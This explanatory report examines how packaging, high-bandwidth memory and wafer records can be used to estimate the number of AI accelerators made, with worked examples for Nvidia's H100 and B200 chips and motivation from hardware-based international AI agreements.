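# Counting AI accelerators from advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory records

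## What are interposers, high-bandwidth memory and substrates, and how could they reveal a chip count?

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100 or B200, is a data-center chip for training and running AI models. Each chip is a package of several pieces. One or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a thin wired layer called an interposer connects them. The interposer sits on the substrate, a layered board that links the package to a server's circuit board. The finished package is the natural unit to count, so a B200, which has two logic dies, counts as one accelerator.

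Chip manufacturing has two broad stages. In the front-end, a factory makes circuits on silicon wafers. In advanced packaging, a factory joins dies cut from those wafers with memory, so closely that they work as one chip. Designers such as Nvidia report revenue every quarter but seldom the number of accelerators they sold, so anyone who wants a total has to infer it from other evidence. Nearly every large accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, and few firms can provide either. Those firms' records could therefore show how many accelerators the industry has made.

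### Inside the package

TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes a teardown of a B200 from a Supermicro server. The B200 had two logic dies, each close to the largest area a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure (26 by 33 millimeters), and eight HBM stacks from the South Korean memory maker SK hynix. A later TechInsights post (2025) adds that each stack has eight memory dies on top of a controller die. That makes 74 dies in one accelerator, two for computing and 72 in the memory stacks.

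The H100 is an older, simpler design. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a single logic die of 814 square millimeters with six places for memory around it. In the 80-gigabyte version, only five hold working stacks. The sixth holds a blank piece of silicon that keeps the package rigid. An analyst who saw six stacks in a photograph and divided the supply of HBM by six would undercount these H100s by a sixth.

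High-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs an interposer because its speed comes from a very wide connection. More than a thousand wires run between the logic die and one stack of HBM3E, the generation in the B200 (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025, *Scaling the Memory Wall*). Neither a circuit board nor a substrate can hold wires that dense, so the stack has to sit at the edge of the logic die, on an interposer. Because a stack of HBM is of little use until someone packages it this way, the memory records are tied to the packaging records.

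### From wafer to finished accelerator

TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the B200's logic dies. It has long made logic dies in Taiwan, and its plant near Phoenix now also makes wafers in volume for Blackwell, the B200's product family, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. One wafer holds dozens of dies. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip production from public data, puts the time to test and cut up a wafer at one to four weeks.

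Wafers can also wait much longer than that. Patel and colleagues report that in 2023 Nvidia ordered a large number of H100 wafers well before anyone had the capacity to package them. TSMC had idle front-end lines because demand for phone and PC chips was weak. It stored the nearly finished wafers in what the industry calls a die bank and kept them on its own books. A count of wafers that summer would have been well above the number of accelerators. Epoch AI has the same problem in its own figures. For Blackwell chips still unfinished at the end of September 2025, it records logic wafers as used but no packaging or HBM.

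Memory makers build the HBM separately. They take wafers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and add vertical copper connections through the silicon. Then they thin the dies and bond them into a stack. Each added layer increases the chance that a stack fails. If each bond succeeds 99 percent of the time, all eight bonds in a B200's stack succeed about 92 percent of the time (0.99⁸). Patel and colleagues call this kind of calculation overly simplified, because small faults that are harmless in one layer can add up in a tall stack. They also think that more of the loss happens earlier, on the DRAM wafers. The useful memory record for counting accelerators is therefore the number of finished stacks a maker ships, not the number of DRAM wafers it starts.

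TSMC joins logic dies and memory in a process it calls CoWoS, short for Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes the steps for CoWoS-S, the version used for the H100. TSMC takes a blank wafer, etches holes partway through it, fills them with copper and lays several levels of wiring on top. This wafer has no transistors and will become the interposers. Machines place onto it logic dies and HBM stacks that have passed their tests, and an oven melts the solder that joins them. TSMC then fills the gaps with resin, encases the dies, and grinds the wafer from below until it is about a tenth of a millimeter thick, which exposes the copper. Finally, it cuts the wafer into separate packages and solders each one to a substrate. The B200 uses a newer version, CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges inside the interposer carry the densest connections, replacing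 the single large sheet of silicon.

Manufacturers attach the dies before cutting the interposer wafer, so analysts give CoWoS capacity in wafers per month. To convert wafers into accelerators, they also need the packages per wafer (how many accelerators of a given design fit on one CoWoS wafer) and the packaging yield (the fraction of packages that work after assembly). When a package fails, its logic dies and memory are scrapped too.

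According to Tom's Hardware, all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity was in Taiwan as of mid-2026, so Blackwell dies made in Arizona were shipped there for packaging. The HBM came from South Korea, Taiwan and Japan, and the substrates mostly from Japan and Taiwan. Other packaging firms, such as ASE and Amkor, offer processes similar to CoWoS but have to buy their interposers from a foundry such as UMC. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that outside packaging firms are adding capacity while TSMC's own remains short, so a count that covers only TSMC may miss a growing share of the packaging.

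Packaging, assembly and final testing take roughly eight weeks, and Nvidia leaves all of it to suppliers. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists TSMC and Samsung for wafers; SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung for memory; and contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron for assembling and testing its final products. It adds that Nvidia may buy memory and substrates directly. Any such purchase appears in both Nvidia's books and the supplier's.

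Each step leaves a record with the company that performs it, and the records come in different units.

| Step | Who performs it for a B200 | Record | Amount in one B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making logic wafers | TSMC, in Taiwan or Arizona | Wafer lots (batches) started and finished | Two dies, out of dozens on a wafer |
| Testing and cutting wafers | TSMC or a contractor | Good and bad dies in each lot | Two good dies |
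| Stacking HBM | SK hynix, in the unit that TechInsights examined | Stacks shipped to each customer | Eight stacks |
| Attaching dies and memory to the interposer | TSMC, in Taiwan | Packaging starts, in CoWoS wafers | A fraction of one wafer |
| Mounting on the substrate | TSMC or a packaging partner | Substrate deliveries | One substrate |
| Final test | Contractors | Pass or fail for each package | One package |

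Any of these records converts to accelerators in much the same way:

accelerators = (units of the component used × packaging yield) ÷ units in one accelerator

Suppose SK hynix delivers eight million memory stacks for B200s, which use eight stacks each, and 95 percent of packages work. That would make 8,000,000 × 0.95 ÷ 8, or 950,000 accelerators. The hard part is finding out which product the stacks went into, how many are still in a warehouse, and what the actual yield was.

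### Why anyone wants a total

Much of the interest comes from people considering international limits on AI. Most proposals for such limits rely on controlling hardware. The treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have monitors track HBM production, logic dies, packaging and testing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that an agreement holds only if every group of accelerators large enough to break it is under control. That requires knowing how many accelerators there are.

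Nobody can currently account for all of the world's frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Looking for the data centers that house the chips would only partly help. Satellites reliably find those above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single H100), but might miss smaller ones.

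The 4.5 million was calculated by subtracting from the 20.2 million total, so it can be no more accurate than that total. If the total leaves out accelerators whose sale no company reported, the real gap is wider. Counting components would provide a separate check on the total. Analysts can also subtract the HBM that all known users consumed from the world's supply. The remainder limits how many unknown accelerators with HBM could exist, provided the supply figure is right and nobody is using old stock.

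American export policy provides a more immediate reason. Under recent rules, licensing sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, requires showing that exports to China will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to US customers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists testing that condition as one use of its data. The test depends on how much packaging, memory and logic the exported chips consume, which a chip count does not show.

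### The nuclear precedent

Arms control has dealt with a similar problem for decades. According to *Science & Global Security* (2014), the nuclear weapon states other than the United States and the United Kingdom keep secret how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium they have made. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) cites an uncertainty of 120 tonnes either way in past production, equivalent to about 5,000 weapons. In *Nuclear Archaeology*, Fetter (1993) proposed that inspectors check a country's declarations by first comparing its reactors' operating records with other paperwork, such as records of uranium purchases, electricity use and spent fuel reprocessing. But anyone who knows a plant well can invent a consistent false history for it, so Fetter also looked for evidence in the reactor itself.

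A reactor makes plutonium when uranium absorbs neutrons, but some neutrons strike the permanent parts of the core instead. In a graphite core, they turn traces of calcium and nickel into radioactive forms that last for thousands of years. These forms build up with the total number of neutrons over the reactor's life, so graphite samples can be used to estimate all the plutonium the reactor could have made. Fetter put the likely accuracy at about 10 percent. The method needs several hundred samples from across the core, according to *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013). It also can't easily distinguish plutonium production from tritium production, because a reactor that uses its spare neutrons to make tritium leaves virtually the same trace in the core.

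Accelerator production has a bottleneck like that of plutonium production. Plutonium comes out of a reactor, and logic dies and HBM come together on an interposer. The physical half of Fetter's method does not carry over, because a soldering oven has no isotope in its walls that rises with each package. The oven's software may log every cycle, but a log is one more record, and Fetter warned in 1993 that people could alter computer files easily and without detection. However, the packaging chain has many owners. SK hynix knows how many stacks it shipped, TSMC knows how many it received, and Nvidia knows what it paid for, so a false count would need the help of several companies in different countries. That protection is much weaker where one government has power over every firm in the chain.

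### Two kinds of user

How useful these records are depends heavily on who can see them. An outside analyst has company accounts, trade reports and teardowns. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI takes year-end estimates from industry reports and assumes steady growth between them. Memory makers do not publish how many HBM stacks they ship, so for HBM Epoch AI works mostly from revenue.

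Estimating a chip count from Nvidia's inventory involves a lot of guesswork. In January 2026 the company held $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones. These figures cover everything Nvidia sells, so Epoch AI assumes that data-center chips make up the same share of inventory as of revenue, 70 to 80 percent, and divides their value by an estimated cost per chip. It also guesses that about 70 percent (range 55 to 82 percent) of the unfinished chips have already used up memory and packaging. It bases this on a chip spending one to four weeks in testing and cutting, then about eight weeks in packaging and later steps.

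An inspector with access to company records, under a treaty or a national law, would not need most of these assumptions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chain-of-custody records, in which firms document every transfer and storage of a component, along with factory inspections and stock audits. With these records, an inspector could find the yield directly and compare SK hynix's shipments with TSMC's receipts. The records could still be falsified or omit some factories.

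The claim to test is that packaging and memory records give a better count of accelerators than front-end wafer records do, meaning one that is closer to the true number of finished packages and has a smaller margin of error. This is plausible for an outside analyst. By Epoch AI's estimates, AI chips take most of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM but only around a tenth of its most advanced logic wafers, and TSMC reports wafer revenue by process generation without separating accelerators from phone chips. Packaging and memory records could add much less for an inspector, because TSMC presumably knows which of its wafer lots are for the B200. The inspector could count the dies in those lots and subtract the ones still waiting in the die bank.

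## Why might these records say more than wafer records?

Wafer fabrication is about as concentrated as packaging and memory, so having few suppliers does not by itself make packaging and memory records better for counting accelerators. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of market concentration, Akimitsu (2026) puts TSMC's share of CoWoS-type packaging at about 90 percent and Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic manufacturing at 92 percent. HBM is less concentrated than packaging, since SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron all make it.

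The important difference is that wafers go to a wider range of buyers than advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory do. An analyst who starts from total production has to subtract everything that isn't an accelerator, and the wafer total includes far more of it, such as processors for phones, PCs and networking equipment.

### How much of each component goes into AI chips?

The most detailed public estimates come from a dataset that Epoch AI launched in May 2026. It covers the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates how many chips were made for each designer, calculates how much of each component those chips needed, and divides that amount by the component's estimated supply.

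The chip numbers come mainly from revenue, so they start as counts of chips sold. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finished the logic wafers about ten weeks before the sale, and that packaging began about eight weeks before it. It then adds chips that were made but not sold. For example, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 chips, which were designed for the Chinese market, after the United States restricted their export in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the write-off covered 600,000 to 700,000 chips. These chips brought in no revenue, but making them had still used wafers, packaging and memory.

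To convert chips into wafers, Epoch AI uses two formulas:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

Die yield is the fraction of dies on a logic wafer that pass testing. Epoch AI calculates the dollar value of HBM by multiplying the number of chips by the memory in each and the price per gigabyte, then dividing by the packaging yield.

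Epoch AI uses a different method for each supply estimate. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from each process generation by an assumed price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned about $8 billion from its 3-nanometer process, which comes to about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. Epoch AI then scales the figure up because TSMC has only about 90 percent of the world's capacity at this level. For CoWoS, it relies on industry reports of capacity, and for HBM, on Micron's estimate that the market was worth $35 billion in 2025.

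Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each one a range and runs the calculation 10,000 times with different values. In the middle estimate for 2025, the four designers used about 87 percent of CoWoS capacity, 90 percent of HBM by value, and 10 percent of advanced logic wafers. Apple alone probably used more wafers from the 3-nanometer family than the four designers combined. These figures leave out designers such as Meta, Microsoft and Huawei, so AI's full share of each component is somewhat higher.

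Epoch AI gives higher shares in a shorter article on the same subject, mainly because it compares the chips with a smaller supply.

| Component | Share in the main study | Share in the shorter article | Supply in the main study | Supply in the shorter article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | About 87% | Over 90% | About 640,000 wafers | 580,000 to 625,000 wafers |
| HBM, by value | About 90% | Over 90% | $35 billion | $31.6 billion |
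| Advanced logic wafers | About 10% | About 12% | About 3.8 million wafers | 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers |

In the main study, Epoch AI assigns each chip's components to the quarter in which TSMC probably used them, then compares the total with supply in the calendar year. In the shorter article, it takes all the chips sold in 2025 and compares them with supply from an earlier twelve months. For logic, it assumes a lag of 16 weeks, so the twelve months run from about September 2024 to August 2025. Supply was growing quickly, so it was smaller in the earlier period, and the same chips make up a larger share of it. The main study implies that the four designers used about 380,000 logic wafers. Dividing that by the supply in the shorter article gives 11 to 12 percent, which accounts for most of the gap.

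Epoch AI also treats unsold chips differently in the two versions. The shorter article assumes that half of the unfinished chips in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories had reached packaging. The main study uses 70 percent for Nvidia and leaves out AMD's unfinished chips, most of which Epoch AI expects to capture in the next quarter's sales. Unlike the shorter article, it also allows for Google and Amazon chips that were still in production at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives a third figure for logic, about 11 percent. The choice between 10, 11 and 12 percent makes little difference to the argument, because all three are far below the shares for packaging and memory.

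### How a small error becomes a large one

Suppose an analyst estimates the total supply of a component, subtracts what everyone other than the AI designers used, and treats the rest as AI chips. Any error in the total passes in full to the much smaller number left at the end. If the other figures are right, then:

percentage error in the AI count = percentage error in the total ÷ AI's share of the total

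A 5 percent error in the total becomes a 50 percent error in the AI count when AI's share of the total is 10 percent, but an error of only about 6 percent when the share is 87 percent. The 5 percent figure is illustrative, and the real error in either total could be larger or smaller.

A five percent error in a count of 3.8 million logic wafers is 190,000 wafers. AI chips used only about 380,000, so the analyst's answer could be anywhere from 190,000 to 570,000. The same error in the CoWoS supply is only 32,000 wafers, compared with about 560,000 used for AI.

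Mistakes about the other customers have an even more uneven effect. If the total is right but the analyst's estimate of their use is 5 percent too low, the AI count from logic wafers would be 45 percent too high, because the other customers use nine times as many of those wafers as AI does. The count from CoWoS would be less than 1 percent too high.

An error of 5 percent or more is plausible for logic wafers. Epoch AI found that its figures for TSMC's 3-nanometer output were 4 to 13 percent higher than SemiAnalysis's in each quarter of 2025. One possible reason is that Epoch AI assumes the same wafer price all year, while the real average changes with the mix of customers and versions of the process. If the assumed price is too low, the estimated number of wafers is too high.

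Die yield adds more uncertainty, because even an analyst who knew exactly how many wafers went to AI would need to know how many of the dies worked. Epoch AI puts typical yields on advanced processes at 50 to 85 percent, with lower yields for larger dies. For CoWoS-S, the older form of the packaging, it assumes that 95 to 99 percent of packages work. The die yield range covers many designs, so the uncertainty for any one chip is narrower. But accelerator dies are among the largest made, and their yields are seldom public.

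The 10 percent share is also going out of date. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expected AI to take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, uses this process, as do new chips from Google and Amazon. At a 60 percent share, a 5 percent error in the total would cause an error of only about 8 percent in the AI portion. By 2027, on these forecasts, 3-nanometer wafers would be almost as good a starting point as CoWoS was in 2025.

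That comparison makes wafer records look slightly more useful than they are. Chiam and colleagues include the ordinary processors and networking chips that go into AI data centers, so someone who subtracted every phone and PC chip would still have to separate the accelerators from these. Blackwell uses an older process from the 5-nanometer family, and Chiam and colleagues expected it to outsell Rubin through 2026. A wafer count for that year would have to cover both processes, each with a different share going to AI.

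### Do the shares assume what they are meant to prove?

Using Epoch AI's shares to support a count of chips is circular. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from revenue, then worked out the components from that number. Anyone who multiplies CoWoS supply by Epoch AI's 87 percent share and converts the result back into chips will get roughly the number Epoch AI started with. If that number was 10 percent too high, the new one will be too, so agreement between them would not be evidence that either is correct.

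However, the dilution argument depends on the ratio between the shares, and an error in the number of chips largely cancels out of that ratio. AI's share of CoWoS is almost nine times its share of logic wafers. If Epoch AI had counted twice as many chips of every type as really existed, the true shares would be about 43 percent and 5 percent, and the first would still be almost nine times the second. The comparison would fail only if Epoch AI were badly wrong about the total supplies, or about how many dies and packages fit on a wafer.

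The supply figures also limit how many chips there can be, because the four designers cannot have used more CoWoS than TSMC and its partners could provide. If Epoch AI's estimate accounts for 87 percent of that supply, the true number of chips can be at most about 15 percent higher, assuming the same mix of chips and a correct supply figure. The supply of logic wafers would allow ten times as many chips. Epoch AI lists checking its chip-sales estimates as one purpose of the component data.

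The 2025 totals pass this test fairly comfortably. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the chance that the four designers' estimated demand exceeded the whole supply was close to zero for CoWoS and about 5 percent for HBM. The test can catch an estimate that is too high but not one that is too low, because the missing chips are then counted in the supply that Epoch AI cannot assign to anyone. That remainder also includes other customers' use, idle capacity, stored components and errors in the model.

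The market research firm TrendForce provides some further support, putting the four designers' combined share of HBM spending in 2025 at 95 percent, compared with Epoch AI's 90 percent. TrendForce may have used some of the same company accounts, so its estimate is weaker evidence than a fully independent one would be.

### Which step has better public records?

For someone outside the industry, wafer production is the better documented step. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the chief financial officer broke down wafer revenue by process generation, with 30 percent from 3-nanometer, 33 percent from 5-nanometer and 3 percent from the new 2-nanometer process. TSMC publishes these figures every quarter.

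TSMC also reports revenue by product type, but the categories are too broad to isolate accelerators. High-performance computing made up 66 percent of revenue in that quarter. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results*, this category includes everything from basic PC processors and game console chips to the largest AI accelerators. Using the 66 percent as AI's share would greatly overcount accelerators.

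TSMC publishes much less about packaging. It planned to spend between $60 billion and $64 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026, with 10 to 20 percent of that going to advanced packaging, testing, mask making and "others" together. When a Goldman Sachs analyst asked how much was for packaging alone, C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, declined to give a separate figure. He explained that the company moves money to wherever the bottleneck is, which had recently included testing machines. The published range covers anything from $6 billion to almost $13 billion for several activities at once, so packaging capacity can't be worked out from it.

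| Component | What companies publish | What an outsider still has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | TSMC's revenue by process generation and by broad product category, every quarter | Price per wafer, die yield and the share used for accelerators |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC's combined spending plans for packaging, testing, mask making and other items | Capacity, how much of it is in use, and each customer's share |
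| HBM | Some revenue figures from memory makers, and Micron's estimates of the total market | Prices, stacks shipped and each customer's purchases |

The packaging total is less accurate than the wafer total, but much more of it is AI chips. With AI shares of 10 percent for wafers and 87 percent for packaging, the packaging total can be almost nine times as uncertain as the wafer total before it gives a worse AI count. If the wafer total is off by 5 percent, the packaging total would have to be off by more than 40 percent. Published estimates of CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025 ranged from 65,000 to 75,000 wafers per month, or about 7 percent either side of the midpoint. Industry reports can share the same mistakes, so the true error may well be larger, but it would have to be several times larger to remove the packaging total's advantage.

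Another weakness of the packaging figures is that they measure capacity rather than production. TSMC's wafer revenue comes from wafers it has shipped, while the CoWoS estimates show how many wafers the lines could process. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 99 percent of capacity in the first quarter of 2025 but only 83 percent in the second, as TSMC opened new lines. An analyst who assigned all of the second quarter's capacity to those designers would have overcounted their chips by about a fifth, though the wafer total could easily produce a larger error.

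### What if the factory's records name the product?

An inspector who can see which wafers were for the B200 doesn't have the dilution problem. All of those wafers are for AI, so a 5 percent error in the number of wafers causes a 5 percent error in the count of accelerators.

Wei's comments on the July 2026 call suggest that TSMC keeps such records. He said the company works with its customers to allocate wafers among ordinary processors, graphics chips and other AI accelerators, although he gave no numbers. He also said TSMC checks the buildings, locations and racks of AI data centers to make sure its chips will not end up in storage.

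Lower dilution therefore gives packaging and memory records an advantage only over aggregate wafer totals. The advantage is large for outside analysts, who have little other front-end data, but an inspector with complete product-level records would not need it.

Even the inspector could still learn more from packaging records than from wafer records, because a finished die is not yet an accelerator. It may have to wait for memory or for a place on a packaging line, as Nvidia's dies did in 2023 and as Huawei's stock of unused dies has in China.

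How much this matters depends on which step is in short supply, and accounts from 2026 differ. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that logic wafers had become the main bottleneck and that the CoWoS shortage was easing. They thought TSMC had little reason to build packaging lines it could not supply with wafers. In July, Wei said packaging was so tight that it "limits my customers' growth". He welcomed a competing technology from Intel because it would let customers package more of TSMC's wafers. The trade publication I-Connect007 reports that TrendForce expects the packaging shortage to start easing slightly by 2027.

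When packaging is the bottleneck, dies can pile up, so a wafer count runs ahead of the number of accelerators. When wafers are the bottleneck, dies go into packaging almost immediately, so wafer and packaging counts can be close. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, a logic wafer is finished ten weeks before the accelerator is sold, and packaging starts eight weeks before. If production were doubling every year, a count of finished wafers would be about 14 percent above current sales and a count of packaging starts about 11 percent above, because both include chips still in production.

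A stockpile of unpackaged dies creates a much bigger difference. To correct a wafer count for it, an inspector would need reliable records of every die in it, including those held by contractors or shipped to another country. Someone counting packaging starts could ignore the stockpile, because none of those dies has reached the packaging line.

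## How is a count worked out from interposer packaging?

An analyst can turn packaging figures into a number of accelerators with one formula:

units = wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

"Wafers" here means the CoWoS wafers that went into one designer's chips. An outside analyst has to build up that number from estimates of total capacity. The whole calculation has six steps:

1. Estimate how many wafers TSMC's packaging lines can process in a month.
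2. Fill in the months between the published year-end figures.
3. Subtract the capacity that stood idle.
4. Assign the remaining wafers to designers such as Nvidia and AMD.
5. Multiply each designer's wafers by the packages per wafer and the packaging yield.
6. Move the result about eight weeks later, to the date when the chips could ship.

### From monthly capacity to one designer's wafers

Epoch AI uses year-end capacity figures for TSMC of 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month for 2023 and 35,000 to 40,000 for 2024. If capacity rose steadily between the midpoints, 14,500 and 37,500, it averaged 26,000 wafers a month in 2024, or 312,000 for the year. Quarterly capacity would have doubled, from about 52,000 wafers in the first quarter to 104,000 in the last.

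This step matters because capacity was growing fast. Multiplying the December 2024 figure by twelve would give 450,000 wafers, which is 44 percent too many.

Some of that capacity may have been idle. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers used 98 percent of it in the last quarter of 2024 and between 83 and 86 percent in each quarter from spring 2025 onward. Epoch AI derived those percentages from chip sales, and there is little other public evidence of how busy the lines were.

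Outsiders mostly rely on investment banks, whose analysts question suppliers and customers, to estimate how wafers are split between designers. JPMorgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, while Epoch AI estimated 187,000 from sales. The two estimates are close, but the total for all designers is less certain. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's 2024 share at about 53 percent, which implies a total of roughly 350,000 wafers. That is 12 percent more than the total from a straight line between the midpoints.

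### How many packages fit on a wafer?

The answer depends on the size of the interposer, which in turn limits the choice of packaging. TSMC offers three versions of CoWoS:

- CoWoS-S, with its single sheet of silicon, is the version in Nvidia's Hopper family, which includes the H100 and H200.
- CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of wiring in an organic material. It costs less but can't hold as many connections.
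- CoWoS-L adds silicon bridges to an organic interposer. Blackwell uses this version because its two logic dies exchange 10 terabytes of data per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*.

A reticle is the largest area that can be printed in one exposure, 26 by 33 millimeters. Interposers are larger than this, so TSMC prints silicon ones in several exposures that join at the edges. Silicon interposers are thin, so larger ones are more likely to crack. In 2023, Patel and colleagues knew of no TSMC plans for a CoWoS-S interposer larger than four reticles, but the company was already working on a six-reticle CoWoS-L interposer.

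Public sources sometimes disagree on which version of CoWoS a chip uses. Epoch AI lists Amazon's Trainium2 under CoWoS-S, but Vardaman (2025), in *Trends and Infrastructure for AI*, lists it under CoWoS-R.

The calculation of packages per wafer starts with the wafer's diameter, which is 300 millimeters. Epoch AI allows for 3 millimeters of unused space around the rim of logic wafers. The same allowance here leaves a usable circle 294 millimeters across.

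The H100's interposer probably measures between 1,600 and 1,700 square millimeters. Vardaman gives an area of about 1,600 for the interposer of the A100, the chip before the H100, which has the same layout. Epoch AI allows 11 by 11 millimeters for each memory stack, so the H100's logic die and six memory sites cover 1,540 square millimeters, not counting the gaps between them. Wccftech describes an earlier TSMC interposer that had room for six stacks and measured 1,700 square millimeters.

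A square of that area has sides of 40 to 41 millimeters. The usable circle holds 29 of them, in rows of 1, 5, 5, 7, 5, 5 and 1. The real interposer is not exactly square, and other interposer shapes and grid positions give counts between 28 and 32.

The area of a B200's interposer has to be estimated from the sizes of the parts on it. Each logic die is close to the size of a full reticle. Two of them with their long edges together make a block 33 millimeters wide and 52 millimeters tall. Four memory stacks down each side add 22 millimeters to the total width. That makes the interposer about 55 by 52 millimeters, or 2,860 square millimeters. A wafer holds 16 interposers of this size, in rows of 2, 4, 4, 4 and 2, and would still hold 16 if each were as large as 3,100 square millimeters.

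| | H100 (Hopper) | B200 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | One, of 814 mm² | Two, each close to 858 mm² |
| Memory sites | Six | Eight |
| Interposer area | About 1,600 to 1,700 mm² | About 2,860 mm² |
| Packages per wafer | About 29 | About 16 |

These are estimates from geometry, and they ignore the narrow lanes that TSMC needs for sawing the wafer. Neither TSMC nor Nvidia publishes the actual numbers, and Epoch AI also relies on estimates. An analyst can easily use the wrong dimensions, because published package sizes usually refer to the substrate, which for Blackwell is 70 by 76 millimeters. Only eight rectangles of that size fit on a wafer, so mistaking the substrate for the interposer would halve the chip count.

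The product family is not always enough to identify the size either. Vardaman lists a smaller Blackwell chip, the B200A, with one logic die and four memory stacks. A wafer would hold far more than 16 of these.

### How many of the packages work?

Epoch AI estimates a yield of 95 to 99 percent for CoWoS-S, a range narrow enough to add little error to the count. The yield for CoWoS-L was much less certain when Nvidia began using it. Epoch AI reports that yields started lower and that a change to one of the chip's masks (the patterns used to print it) had solved the problem by late 2024. Epoch AI's separate estimate of the B200's manufacturing cost still uses a yield range of 65 to 95 percent. A wafer produces about 10 working B200s at 65 percent and about 15 at 95 percent.

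In May 2026, TSMC vice president Yuan Li-pen said that yields for the company's 5.5-reticle CoWoS had passed 98 percent (Chang and Chao, 2026, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*). Jun He, who runs TSMC's advanced packaging, repeated the figure in August and said it held across several customers' AI products and reached 99 percent for some (TrendForce, 2026, *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield*). These packages are presumably CoWoS-L, since 5.5 reticles is well beyond the four-reticle limit for silicon interposers.

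A company has an interest in reporting high yields, and neither account explains which failures TSMC counts. A package that passes at TSMC could still fail a later test. But if the figures are roughly right, yield is a minor source of error for current production. The figures should not be applied to 2024, when CoWoS-L was new.

### A worked example for Nvidia in 2024

JPMorgan's 192,000 wafers can now be converted into chips. Suppose all of them were for Hopper, with 29 packages per wafer and a 97 percent yield:

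192,000 × 29 × 0.97 = 5.4 million

If all of them were for Blackwell, with 16 packages per wafer and an 80 percent yield (the middle of Epoch AI's range), the answer would be less than half as large:

192,000 × 16 × 0.80 = 2.5 million

Nvidia was making both in 2024, so the answer depends on how it divided the wafers.

| Blackwell's share of the wafers | Hopper chips | Blackwell chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
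| None | 5.4 million | 0 | 5.4 million |
| 10% | 4.9 million | 0.2 million | 5.1 million |
| 20% | 4.3 million | 0.5 million | 4.8 million |
| 50% | 2.7 million | 1.2 million | 3.9 million |
| All | 0 | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The total falls by about 300,000 chips for every 10 percent of the wafers used for Blackwell instead of Hopper. In the spring of 2024, the market research firm TrendForce expected Blackwell to start ramping up in the fourth quarter and make up less than 10 percent of that year's high-end GPUs, according to its memory-market site DRAMeXchange. Each working Blackwell chip uses about 2.2 times as much of a wafer as a Hopper chip, so 10 percent of the chips would take about 20 percent of the wafers. The total is therefore likely between 4.8 and 5.4 million chips.

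The other inputs widen the range. With 28 to 32 Hopper packages per wafer, CoWoS-S yields of 95 to 99 percent and CoWoS-L yields of 65 to 95 percent, the total could be from 4.5 to 6.1 million. Even this range assumes that JPMorgan's wafer count is correct.

These chips entered packaging in 2024, and many of them could not have shipped that year. Epoch AI puts the delay between packaging and sale at eight weeks, with a range of six to ten. To keep the calculation simple, it assigns two-thirds of the packaging for each quarter's sales to the previous quarter and one-third to the same quarter. On that assumption, two-thirds of the wafers that enter packaging between October and December become chips that ship the following year.

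If Nvidia's wafers grew in line with TSMC's capacity, about 64,000 of the 192,000 entered packaging in the last quarter of 2024, and about 43,000 of those became chips that shipped in 2025. Chips shipped in 2024 also came from about 18,000 wafers that entered packaging at the end of 2023, when capacity was much smaller. Shipments in 2024 therefore correspond to about 167,000 wafers. If all the chips were Hopper, this lowers the count from 5.4 million to 4.7 million.

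The delay has a larger effect when a designer starts a new product late in the year. In January 2026, JPMorgan expected AMD to use 90,000 wafers that year, with 55,000 to 60,000 of them in the fourth quarter because mass production of its MI450 accelerator would not begin until August or September (Deep News, *JPMorgan Raises TPU Forecast Again on CoWoS Capacity Support*, 2026). Under Epoch AI's rule, more than 40 percent of AMD's wafers for 2026 would become chips that ship in 2027.

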